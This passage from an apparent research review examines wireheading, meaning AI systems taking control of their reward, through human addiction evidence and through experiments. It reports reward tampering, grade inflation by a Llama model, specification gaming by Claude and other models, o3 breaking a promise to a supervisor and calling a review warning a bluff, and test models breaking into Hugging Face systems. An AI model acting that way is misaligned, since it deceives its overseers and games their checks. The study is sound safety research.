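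More recent toy models address the role of early learning directly. *Physics of RL*, from early 2026, examines when training would favor reasoning about reward over behavior that earns reward without such reasoning. In its model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, and with enough variety it dominates by the end even if it is very rare at the start. A plausible reason is that a habit suited to one task gains strength only on that task, whereas a general strategy of working out what earns reward and doing it can gain strength on every task. With 100 kinds of task and ten attempts at each, the general strategy has up to 1,000 chances to gain strength, while each specialized habit has ten.

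Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* finds that the outcome can depend heavily on which strategies the learner tries first, because strategies that start ahead tend to get further ahead. This is compatible with the result on variety, since a specialized habit can keep its early lead if the agent mostly repeats similar tasks but lose it if the tasks keep changing. A brain-like agent that went on learning in the open world would meet many kinds of tasks, so its early habits would be less protected than those of an agent with a narrow job. But the reward-seeking in *Physics of RL* is a way of reasoning about how to earn reward, and an agent could reason like that on every task without wanting to touch the circuit that produces the reward signal.

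## 2024 to 2026: what human restraint shows about a built agent

When Byrnes and Slepnev argued about the reward button in 2025, they agreed that a well-informed person can have no wish to take cocaine. Slepnev concluded that reinforcement learning within a lifetime can't fully explain human motivation. If so, people have some protection that a machine with the brain's learning rules would lack. Byrnes took it as given that the brain works by reinforcement learning, and concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't make a learner want cocaine. On his view, the machine could be just as indifferent as the person.

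Human restraint is therefore weak evidence about a machine until we know what causes it. There are at least five candidate explanations, and they make different predictions:

| Why most people leave the signal alone | Proposed by | What a machine would do |
|---|---|---|
| Their values formed around other things, and they judge the offer by those values | Byrnes | Leave the signal alone, if it forms other values before it tries the button |
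| They seek reward but forecast it badly, and guilt weighs heavily | Herd | Seize the signal once it forecasts well |
| Evolution gave them an attachment to reality | Slepnev | Drift toward the signal, unless designers supply a similar attachment |
| The thought of abandoning other people hurts | Byrnes | Lack this restraint, if its reward ignores its thoughts |
| Reward is evidence about value, so forged reward is misleading | de Font-Reaulx | Decline to forge the signal, if it is rational and knows the source |

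More than one of these could be true of the same person.

### Values, forecasts and evolution

The early-values explanation applies to a machine only if it judges plans with a learned value function, as Byrnes expects in *Reward Function Design* (2025). Even then, the prediction depends on what the machine has experienced.

In Herd's account of bad forecasting, people are put off Nozick's experience machine because they vividly imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind. But someone inside the machine wouldn't know they had left anyone, so guilt wouldn't reduce their reward. By Herd's standard, a better forecaster wouldn't count that guilt as a lasting loss.

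Herd therefore expects more sophisticated pleasure-seekers to accept the machine. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted this, since some very rational people would give up reward for what they hold most dear. The surveys provide little support for Herd's prediction. Among philosophers who took a side in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 86 percent would refuse, almost the same share as among Weijers's students. Philosophers have had more time than students to correct a bad forecast, though some also have a theory to defend.

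Slepnev argued that evolution did much of the learning over many generations, so people inherit a particular way of caring about what is real. He suggested that designers should likewise do some of the learning outside the agent. The inherited trait can't be an adaptation to heroin or electrodes, which are too recent, so it would have to be a general preference for real things over imitations. It is hard to see how an inborn circuit with no concept of "real" could produce such a preference. Byrnes agrees that inborn drives shape adult desires fairly predictably across ordinary upbringings, so he and Slepnev disagree mainly about what evolution contributed.

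### Reward that depends on thoughts

Byrnes's second explanation concerns the reward function. Unlike a behaviorist reward function, a thought-dependent one also responds to what the agent is thinking. Byrnes argues in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* that almost every reward function in the research literature, including those for language models, is behaviorist.

The difference matters most when nobody is watching. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes compares a penalty for lying, which sounds sensible, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds dangerous. A behaviorist reward function can't distinguish the two, because it can penalize only lies that someone detects.

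*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives a human contrast in a thought experiment. An all-powerful being offers Byrnes a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that would vaporize a planet of billions of happy aliens, so far away that nobody would ever find out. He wouldn't press it, because thinking about the aliens sets off a negative reward in his brain that is as real and immediate as the one from stubbing a toe. He therefore doesn't think he is ignoring his own reward when he refuses.

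Suppose an agent gains 5 units of reward from cheating an absent person and loses 8 from thinking about the victim. With a thought-dependent reward function, the total is −3, so the agent learns to dislike cheating. With a behaviorist one, the thought doesn't affect the reward, so the total is 5 and the agent learns to cheat whenever it can get away with it.

Compassion for absent people can last even though the brain gets no sign that they are there. Byrnes hypothesizes that inborn circuits detect faces, voices and touch, and use them to train a predictor that recognizes when a person is dealing with another human being. The predictor would learn only when someone is physically present. At other times it would keep running with a learning rate of zero, so the thought of a distant friend could still set it off. If the brain instead treated every thought of an absent friend as a false alarm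 and corrected it at a learning rate of 0.2, the response would fall from 1 to about 0.11 after ten such thoughts.

This gives guilt a different role than in Herd's account. Someone who considers leaving their children for an experience machine feels bad at the thought. That feeling is a real reward signal that arrives during planning, so better forecasts of life inside the machine wouldn't remove it.

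The protection can fail, because people can avoid thinking about those they harm, and someone with nobody to leave behind could plug in without guilt. Not every thought-dependent reward is helpful, either. Byrnes believes that a curiosity drive, which also depends on thoughts, would make a machine harder to align with human wishes.

A commenter on *Perils* attributes to culture much of the compassion that Byrnes attributes to instinct. The commenter says that for most of history people lived beside slaves and felt little compassion for them, until argument and example extended their sympathies. If so, a machine might learn compassion from human writing without any inborn social drive. But learning to reason about suffering doesn't necessarily make a system find it unpleasant to cause suffering.

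### Reward as evidence

The remaining explanation, which de Font-Reaulx calls *evidentialism* and presented at a symposium in May 2026, starts from a puzzle. Whatever serves as reward in people seems to have to meet two requirements. It must be simple enough for inborn circuits to produce, because it trains everything else, and it must be worth pursuing, because an ideal reinforcement learner tries to get as much of it as possible. The taste of sugar is simple enough, and the well-being of one's children is worth pursuing, but it is hard to find anything that meets both requirements.

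One standard account of reward, *nativism*, identifies it with the inborn signals that food, sex and injury trigger. On this view, science and love are only ways to get more of those signals. The *goal-based view* identifies reward with achieving goals a person has acquired, which leaves open where those goals came from.

de Font-Reaulx lists Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, as holders of the goal-based view. They describe what they call the reward paradox. A video game sends a program its score through a dedicated channel, but nothing in nature sends an animal a score. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace are sensory observations like any others, so the animal has to work out their value for itself.

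Juechems and Summerfield propose that animals compare their current state with a desired one, or *setpoint*, and that reward is the reduction in the distance between them. Suppose an animal is 1 unit short of food and 3 units short of water. Its distance from the setpoint is √(1² + 3²), or 3.16. A unit of water reduces this to 2.24, for a reward of 0.93, while a unit of food reduces it only to 3, for a reward of 0.16. They suggest that people also learn setpoints for things like money, health and moral worth.

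This kind of agent stops wanting water once it has enough, so it has no reason to raise a signal without limit. But if it cares about the reading on its internal gauge, it could tamper with the gauge to make the reading match its target.

According to evidentialism, inborn reward signals do the training, but the target is *basic value*, a quantity that the mind represents and tries to estimate. De Font-Reaulx argues by comparison with vision that just as the brain's estimate of distance is about the object rather than the retina, its estimate of value is about the food rather than the reward signal that the food sets off.

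de Font-Reaulx's dissertation, *The Pursuit of Value*, extends the idea: rational agents no more determine how valuable an option is than how much it weighs. The dissertation also argues against identifying reward signals with pleasure, which fits the evidence that wanting and liking can come apart.

### The hidden parameter

In the formal model, a hidden parameter θ determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in situation s and ending up in s′. The agent never sees θ. It receives an observation o, such as a reward signal, and updates its belief b about θ with Bayes' rule:

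new b(θ) ∝ P(o | s, a, s′, θ) × old b(θ)

It then rates its options by averaging over the values of θ it still considers possible. If its model of how signals arise is correct and the signals aren't systematically misleading, its belief settles on the true θ. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observation and the target are the same number.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 50 percent chance that helping people has basic value. After the agent helps someone, a reward signal has an 80 percent chance of appearing if helping is valuable and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. When the signal appears, the agent's confidence rises to 80 percent. If the agent has wired the signal to stay on, the signal appears whether or not helping is valuable, so the agent's confidence stays at 50 percent. The agent learns nothing about value from the signal, and doesn't gain anything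 else from it if u_θ doesn't include the signal. This is why de Font-Reaulx concludes that a rational agent of this kind doesn't wirehead.

Brains may not carry out this calculation, so de Font-Reaulx also gives a condition under which the simpler temporal-difference rule reaches the right values:

E[o | s, a, s′] = u_θ*(s, a, s′)

where θ* is the true value of θ. In other words, the signal can be noisy, but its average has to equal the basic value of each step. The result also assumes that the agent keeps a separate estimate for every situation, as in a table.

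If an apple with a basic value of 2 gives a signal of 1 half the time and 3 the other half, the learner's estimate settles at 2. But if candy with a basic value of 1 gives an average signal of 4, the estimate settles at 4, and more candy doesn't correct it. If a button with a basic value of 0 gives a signal of 100, the estimate settles at 100. The guarantee therefore fails for wireheading, where the signal and basic value differ most.

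An agent could get both results if it reflected like the Bayesian but had a simple learner underneath. The comparison with vision suggests that people are like this. A stick half under water still looks bent to someone who understands refraction, and a person who knows exactly why a drug feels good can still crave it.

Evidentialism also doesn't guarantee that basic value is good. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, and imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness whether or not anything is holy. A machine could treat its reward as evidence, refuse to fake it, and still pursue something its designers would hate.

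### Can the agent tell value from the signal?

The Bayesian agent ignored the forged signal because it already knew which signals were forged. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which de Font-Reaulx cites as a related model, examines what happens when an agent has to find this out. It models each observed reward as the true reward altered by a *corruption function*, which can differ from one situation to the next.

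In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Suppose the sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.2 when the robot bakes cakes. These readings fit a world in which the sensor is accurate, but they fit equally well a world in which it reports 1 minus the truth:

| Activity | True reward if the sensor is accurate | True reward if the sensor is reversed |
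|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 |
| Baking cakes | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Whatever the robot does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1, so doing better in one means doing worse in the other. Everitt and colleagues used this symmetry to prove that, if no kind of corruption can be ruled out, every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss any strategy could suffer.

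They then made the problem easier. In the proof of their next result, the sensor is wrong in at most two situations, and most situations offer a decent true reward. They compared an ordinary reward maximizer with an agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence of the true reward, which it tries to maximize. Both can do almost as badly as possible. With ten situations where the sensor might be wrong, each can lose 0.9 of reward per step in the long run, out of a maximum of 1.

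The evidence-using agent fails because it can learn about each situation only by being in it. If the shower exaggerates its own reward, nothing the robot experiences elsewhere contradicts this. The agent comes to prefer whatever reading it considers the best sign of true reward, and a corrupt situation can produce that reading. Everitt and Hutter had found a similar weakness in an agent whose beliefs about value follow whatever reward it observes. Treating reward as evidence therefore isn't enough to stop an agent from pursuing a false signal.

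Everitt and colleagues' remedy is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one situation while it is in another. Suppose a robot's sensor can be wrong in the kitchen or the shower but not both. If the sensor reports in both rooms that the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0, the robot can be sure of those values, because the sensor would have to be wrong in both rooms for either value to be false. In general, the agent can learn the truth about a situation if it can observe it from somewhere known to be reliable, or from more than twice as many places as could be faulty. The feedback could come from a supervisor's behavior, from stories, or from occasional careful evaluations by people.

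People get a lot of decoupled feedback about drugs. They can hear about heroin from former users, watch what happens to a friend, and judge both while sober. An agent that controlled every channel through which it learned about value would lose this advantage, but it could still use what it had already learned when deciding whether to take control.

The AI safety researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed a less formal version of the evidential view in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* (2024). They describe someone who enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, and then learns that the dish is made of ant larvae. The person feels disgust but knows that people have an automatic aversion to eating insects, so they give the disgust less weight as evidence of their own values.

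This is ordinary *explaining away*. Suppose the person starts with a 50 percent probability that a food goes against their values, and would certainly feel disgust if it did. If they would feel disgust only 10 percent of the time when it didn't, feeling disgust raises the probability to 91 percent. If the food is an insect dish that would disgust them 90 percent of the time anyway, the probability rises only to 53 percent.

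A follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, applies this to drugs. If half of a television screen suddenly turns blue, a viewer assumes the set has broken, not that the object on the screen has changed. Likewise, someone who feels a drug rush can conclude that something is interfering with their reward signals, not that their values have changed.

A commenter replied that some users don't see it this way and say that they like the drug and that it is awesome. The commenter also described an allergy pill that makes someone so tired that they stop caring about their New Year's resolutions and just want to go to bed. At some point that desire stops seeming like interference and becomes their own. The commenter thinks people call a desire an intrusion when they already dislike the idea of acting on it. If that is right, an agent's judgment about which signals are forged depends partly on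 the values that the forged signals could change.

The deeper problem that Everitt and Hutter identified also remains, because no reward can rule out the hypothesis that basic value is the signal itself. So an agent with enough independent evidence can learn that a particular signal is unreliable, but it can't learn from the signal that something else is what matters.

### Trying the explanations on people

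Almost every explanation can account for people who have never tried a drug. Their most common reason is lack of interest, which could come from values formed early or from expecting little reward. The social explanation fits less well, because non-users mention their own health and the law more than the effect on other people.

Drinking alcohol fits poorly with the idea of a built-in attachment to reality, because most adults have tried it and generally know that the warm feeling comes from the drink. It also fits poorly with evidentialism as a description of everyday behavior, although many people drink for the taste and the company.

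The soldiers in Vietnam and the patients with Parkinson's disease provide a better test. Most of the soldiers who became addicted recovered after returning home. Any inherited attachment to reality was the same in both places, as was their knowledge of where the high came from, so neither can explain why their behavior changed so much.

The other explanations can all account for soldiers using less heroin once they were home. On Byrnes's account of early values, using heroin created a desire, which weakened when the soldiers left the cues behind. On Herd's account, heroin at home was weaker and more expensive, so a forecaster would expect less from it. Soldiers who came home were also back among people whose disappointment they would have to think about. These changes happened together, so we can't separate their effects using the figures.

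The patients who developed compulsive gambling or shopping fit evidentialism better than the soldiers do. Their medication disturbed the reward system, and they came to overvalue whatever they were doing, as someone trusting a faulty instrument might. If their brains treated reward as evidence, telling them the medication was responsible should weaken the urge to gamble, even at the same dose. A clinic could test this. The patients who took far too many pills fit less well, since at least some of them knew what the pills did.

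Surveys about the experience machine come closest to removing the practical drawbacks. In Hindriks and Douven's survey, more people accepted a pill than the machine. A pill doesn't take people away from their families, so this result fits both Herd's account of guilt and Byrnes's account of painful thoughts. The pill's familiarity could also explain it.

Slepnev and de Font-Reaulx have more trouble explaining the responses to De Brigard's reversed story. About half the students chose to stay in the machine, but most should have left if people have a strong inborn attachment to reality or discount any reward they know to be manufactured. Early values explain the result more easily, as loyalty to the people inside. A thought-dependent reward function predicts much the same result, since it would hurt to think of leaving parents who seem real.

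On balance, the human evidence favors early values combined with strong effects of price, access and company. It doesn't rule out Herd's account, because almost any choice is consistent with a reward maximizer that makes mistakes. Everitt and Hutter use the experience machine to distinguish a reward maximizer, which would enter it, from an agent with a utility function over states of the world, which would refuse. The test is ambiguous for people, because a refusal could come from a different goal or from a poor forecast.

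### From people to machines

The most informative test would be to offer unlimited reward with no drawbacks to someone who forecasts well and hasn't tried it. Herd's agent would accept, but an agent with early values of the kind Byrnes describes could still be uninterested. The drawbacks of drugs rule out this test for people, but a machine could get close to it. It has no organs to damage, and the effect of a reward stored as a number in memory need not weaken with use. So the two explanations predict different behavior under conditions that are rare among people but could be normal for machines.

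A machine would also lack human social drives unless someone built or trained them in. Byrnes regards the human reward function as proof that reward can produce compassion and respect for norms, at least sometimes. He has spent years trying to work out how, but says his hypotheses still need experimental data and that nobody knows the right reward function for a powerful machine. If thoughts of abandoned children keep many people out of the experience machine, a brain-like agent with a behaviorist reward function would have no equivalent motive and so one less reason to leave its reward signal alone, though its early values might still lead it to do so.

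The other large difference between people and machines is how easily they could change their own reward signals. A person needs a surgeon or a dealer, and the soldiers' experience suggests that this inconvenience prevents a lot of addiction. A machine might need only permission to change a file. It could use that permission to change its reward signal or to protect the values it already has, depending on what it wants when it gets access.

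A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* imagined a person whose brain stops producing reward signals and who receives a controller for programming new ones. The commenter expected the person to recreate something like their old signals, including excitement at solving problems and disgust at eating bugs. The reply from the post's side agreed, comparing the person's remembered values to a backup used to restore a lost database. But it added that a mind that had never had values or rewards would have no particular reason to choose one set of signals over another.

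Another commenter thought that a toddler who understood reward and optimization would wirehead immediately, because toddlers haven't yet learned which changes to their values to reject. Human children come to care about other things long before they could understand their reward circuits, but a machine could read about its own reward code in a manual on its first day.

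## 2018 to 2026: experiments that gave artificial learners access to their reward

Experimenters can let an artificial learner control its own reward without most of the problems that complicate the human evidence. In a 2018 forerunner of these experiments, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir worked out the conditions under which a simple reinforcement learner playing the video game Snake would develop "addictive" behavior toward a drug-like reward.

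In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave learners more direct control through a button that reset the internal state from which a program calculated part of their reward. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this is tampering with the reward function's input.

### A button that resets the needs

In a task called DoorKey, Metoyer's learner moves through a small grid and has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Reaching the goal at step t earns a reward of 1 − 0.9t/640. A learner that starts by acting at random rarely gets there, so Metoyer added an internal reward modeled on drives such as hunger. The learner has three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows slightly at every step and falls when the learner satisfies it. The total drive, D, is the sum of the squares of the three needs, and the internal reward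 for a step is the amount by which D falls.

D started at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75. In some runs, one of the learner's seven actions, which otherwise did nothing, acted as a button that set all three needs to zero. Pressing it on the first step therefore gave an immediate reward of 0.75.

The learner solved DoorKey in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the learner has to unlock a door and pick up a ball. It succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none of the 20 with it.

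It would be natural to conclude that pressing the button simply paid better than doing the task, but it didn't, because the internal reward has a ceiling. When the rewards for an episode of T steps are added up, every intermediate value of D appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign, so they cancel:

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T₋₁ − D_T) = D₀ − D_T ≤ 0.75

Pressing again doesn't let the learner exceed this limit. If each need grows by 1/160 per step after the first press, then after 16 steps each need is at 0.1 and D is at 0.03. A second press earns 0.03, which only makes up for the 0.03 the learner lost while the needs were growing. Metoyer proves that the limit also holds when later rewards count for less.

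A learner can therefore earn at most 0.75 in an episode if it never finishes the task. The shortest solution to DoorKey typically takes 17 steps, and finishing that quickly earns about 0.98 in addition to any reward from the needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and found that, with the button available, the best solutions earned at least 1.46 on every layout after discounting. These solutions involved pressing the button once or twice and still finishing the task. The trained DoorKey learners earned only about 0.7.

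So skill at maximizing reward doesn't explain why these learners gave up the task. They didn't press the button constantly either. When the needs grew slowly, they pressed it on 6 to 10 percent of steps, less than the 14 percent expected from choosing among seven actions at random. When the needs grew faster, they pressed it on 19 to 27 percent. Otherwise their behavior stayed close to random.

Metoyer suggests that a nearly random learner presses the button often enough to keep its needs low and collect most of the available reward of 0.75, and that these frequent rewards drown out the rare reward for finishing. This explanation is untested, but the training records fit it. In DoorKey, 79 of the 80 runs with the button reached the goal at least once. Of the 77 that reached it and still failed, only seven had partly learned the task and then lost it.

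Metoyer's learner had no self-model. It used a policy-gradient method called PPO, so it didn't plan, and it had no world-model to predict what the button would do, so it could only find out by pressing it. The result is therefore evidence about whether experiencing control of the reward changes behavior, but not about whether knowing about the reward does.

The evidence is limited even on the effects of experience, because the button was available from the first step of training. The learner had no time to come to value anything else first. In 2022, Turner had advised keeping a reward button out of reach early in training.

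Some learners without a button gamed the internal reward instead. When the needs in DoorKey grew quickly, learners in most runs ended up repeatedly picking up and dropping the key. This relieved one need but left the other two high, so they lost reward overall. In KeyCorridor, learners picked up the key repeatedly early in training but almost always stopped. A learner can therefore end up specification gaming or tampering without being good at getting reward.

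Metoyer also charged the learner for each press, using 20 DoorKey runs at each price:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

Metoyer had predicted that only about three runs would solve the task with a penalty of 0.1 per press. In a simplified version of the grid, the best strategy stops using the button once the penalty exceeds about 0.011, because the needs get relieved on the way to the goal anyway. A small penalty was therefore enough to remove most of the pressing. Designers could use this remedy only if they could detect presses in a way the learner couldn't interfere with.

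Without the button, the internal reward helped in the same setting. All 20 runs that had it solved DoorKey, compared with 11 of 20 that had only the reward for finishing. Once the button was added, runs with the internal reward did worse than those with only the reward for finishing.

### Learners that check an experience before learning from it

Byrnes suggested that an AI that could edit its own code might inspect each change to its desires before accepting it. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built a simple learner that does something similar. When an experience brings an unexpected reward, the program makes two temporary copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and the other without it. It then predicts how each copy would behave and scores the result by the original learner's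 present standards:

G = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ, aₙ)

The sum covers the next n steps. R is the reward the learner has learned to expect from taking action a in situation s, and Q is its learned estimate of the value of everything after that. If the copy that trained on the experience scores lower, the program discards the experience.

In one test, the learner is supposed to move a box upward, but a faulty cell gives a bonus reward of 5. The learner can get the most reward by repeatedly triggering the bonus while moving the box down. A copy of the learner that has learned from the bonus starts to move the box down. This behavior rates poorly by the original learner's standards, so the program rejects the bonus.

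Opryshko and colleagues tried the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks. In all seven, it did about as well as a learner trained on the reward the designers intended. Ordinary learners exploited the flaws, despite starting from the same early training, which contained no exploits. As the pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue would expect, early values did not last on their own in these simple learners.

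Stopping all learning after the early training also prevented new bad habits, but in the robot tasks it left the learner much less capable. Checking each suspicious experience avoided that loss of ability.

The method depends heavily on the learner starting with good standards. For the grid worlds, the experimenters supplied these by training the learner in versions without the exploit. They also usually gave it an accurate model of the environment for its predictions. In one grid world, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, and the learner predicted the results with a model that the bucket could not distort. A brain-like agent would have to learn such a model itself.

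Opryshko and colleagues prove that if every score is within ε of the true value, accepting an experience can make the predicted behavior worse by at most 2ε, compared with ignoring it. This bound applies to one experience at a time, so many small losses could still add up to the kind of gradual drift that Byrnes describes.

This learner doesn't have a self-model either. Engineers built the check into its training, whereas Byrnes expects a capable agent to want such protection for itself. The check also differs from deliberate incomplete exploration, because the learner has the experience but doesn't learn from it.

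### Language models that grade themselves

Language models can at least describe their own reward process, so they might provide evidence about the effects of knowing about reward as well as experiencing it. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to do a task and then grade their own answers. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

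They also proved that always claiming full marks is the best strategy if rewards run from 0 to 1, a grade of 1 is always available, and honest work earns at most some r below 1. Each honest step then earns the model at least 1 − r less than claiming full marks would.

The Llama model inflated its own grades when it wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. When its grade was its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed around 0.05. A version that didn't grade itself and got its reward from the outside measure reached an accuracy of about 0.20. Grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence, and control of the reward accounted for the rest. When the models classified film reviews, the inflation was only about 0.20.

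Africa and Ting call this wireheading, and in a sense it is, since the model sets its own reward. But the quality of the summary had no effect on the reward in that condition, so training didn't encourage good summaries. High grades became more common, as any rewarded output would. The model didn't need to understand what a grade was for, let alone want reward for its own sake. The Mistral model still got about 75 percent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so inflating grades doesn't always stop a model from doing the task.

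*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which tampering was less convenient. Denison and colleagues trained a version of Anthropic's Claude on a series of tasks it could game, then gave it the opportunity to change its own reward function. It did so in well under 1 percent of about 33,000 trials. Gaming can therefore generalize to tampering, though it rarely did in this experiment.

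### Gaming a task or wanting the reward

Turner has used the rarity of tampering in Denison's experiment to defend his view. In a later essay, he distinguishes specification gaming from *reward optimization*, in which a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. He thinks people often treat gaming as evidence of reward optimization because they call both "reward hacking".

Specification gaming is common. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, gave models eight kinds of task that they could game. In one, a model had to summarize several articles, but one of the files was empty and the grader checked only the format of the answers. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the grader's code and invented a summary. All the leading models they tested gamed most of the eight tasks at least some of the time.

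They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement training for reasoning. Gaming increased by 32 to 170 percent. On average, it rose far more on coding tasks than on others, probably because much of the training involved code. This shows that reinforcement makes gaming more likely, but not whether the models have come to care about reward. They could instead have learned habits that earned reward during training.

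If a model is pursuing reward, its behavior should change when its beliefs about reward change, whereas a habit should persist. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used this difference to test saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in its reinforcement training, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. For the other copy, they swapped these preferences. The documents never showed a model acting on either preference.

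Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended largely on what it believed the grader rewarded. OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite in each case, so the model can't simply have been using the grader's preference to infer what the leaders wanted. The same trend appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks.

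This is the best evidence so far that new knowledge about reward can change what a trained system does without any new experience of reward. No grader had ever rewarded these models under the rules in the documents. The documents resemble the donut label in de Font-Reaulx's example. The late version apparently already gave weight to what a grader would reward, so it could act immediately on new information about the grader.

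Højmark and colleagues tested one training run and mostly short coding tasks, so other models may differ. They also checked their method on models they had trained to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leaders. The method usually identified which of the three a model was trained to please, though it had trouble with the model trained to please the user.

OpenAI found that o3's written reasoning discussed how its tasks were graded or monitored more often as its reinforcement training went on, including in games. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* (2026), a prompt asks for an odd or even number, but a hint indicates that the grading rewards the opposite. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model. It sometimes did this even when the experimenters warned that people would review its reasoning, and in some cases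 it concluded in its reasoning that the warning was a bluff.

But a model can follow a grader without wanting to seize the reward signal. In the promise test, the model could satisfy the grader only by finishing the task or being honest, and it could not change the grader. It might also have cared about reward as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The discussion of the odd-and-even test concludes that no one can yet tell these motives apart in this model.

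Turner's two predictions set a higher standard. The first is that nobody will publish a system that becomes a reward optimizer through ordinary reinforcement training. To disprove it, a system that could have either more reward or the completed task, but not both, would have to choose the reward at least 70 percent of the time, in many different settings. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, without anyone having told it to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so. The second prediction would fail only if there were also good evidence that the behavior didn't come from training on text about misaligned AI, such as a replication in a model trained without any text about AI. The o3 results don't disprove either prediction, because the models never tampered with the grading.

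A model could become quite dangerous without meeting that standard. In 2026, models being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (nostalgebraist, 2026) interprets this as flexible pursuit of reward, because the models changed their approach when an attempt failed. It contrasts this behavior with reflexes, such as the stock phrases that models keep using after a user asks them to stop.

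In nostalgebraist's experience, the same models rarely cheat in everyday work, and he suggests that they pursue reward mainly when a task looks like it will be graded. A co-author of the o3 study replied that models regularly cheat on ordinary coding tasks too. If behavior does depend this much on the setting, the question of whether a model "wants reward" may not have a single answer.

### How far the evidence applies to a brain-like agent

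Byrnes argues in *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026) that different kinds of training give language models different faults. In initial training, models learn to predict text, and their predictions then become their behavior, which Byrnes thinks is very different from how brains work. Training on human approval tends to produce flattery, and training with automatic checkers tends to produce ruthless attempts to pass the check.

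When a language model reasons about reward, it's hard to tell whether it learned to do so because the reasoning led to higher reward or because it is imitating the many stories and essays in its training text about AI systems that want reward. A model may also write "to get higher reward, I should do this" as a loose way of saying that it wants to do well. A brain-like agent wouldn't automatically imitate what it reads, so one way that a language model could come to talk and act like a reward-seeker wouldn't apply to it.

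Turner had argued that a system wouldn't know about reward early in training, so early reinforcement couldn't strengthen thoughts about it. He no longer thinks this applies to language models, because they already know the concept of reward when reinforcement begins. Partly for that reason, he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. His earlier argument still seems a reasonable description of people.

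A brain-like agent could form values either before or after it understands reward. If it started with no knowledge, its reward signal would shape its values while it learned language and enough about computers to understand a description of its own reward function. But engineers might first let it build a world-model from text and video with the reward signal switched off. It would then understand reward before it valued anything, as a language model does, and its other values would get no head start from "Finders Keepers".

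Most language models also stop learning after release, so they usually have no reward signal to tamper with. A brain-like agent would keep receiving one, so the lack of tampering by released models offers only limited reassurance about such an agent.

No learner in these experiments had all three of a self-model, a learned value function for rating plans, and access to its own reward signal. A closer test could start with a model-based learner that already solves DoorKey. The experimenters would turn off random exploration, give the learner a description of what the reset button does, and only then put the button within reach. If the learner pressed it, knowledge would have been enough to create the desire. The desire would have come from experience if the learner ignored the button until the experimenters pressed it for the learner, and then kept pressing it.
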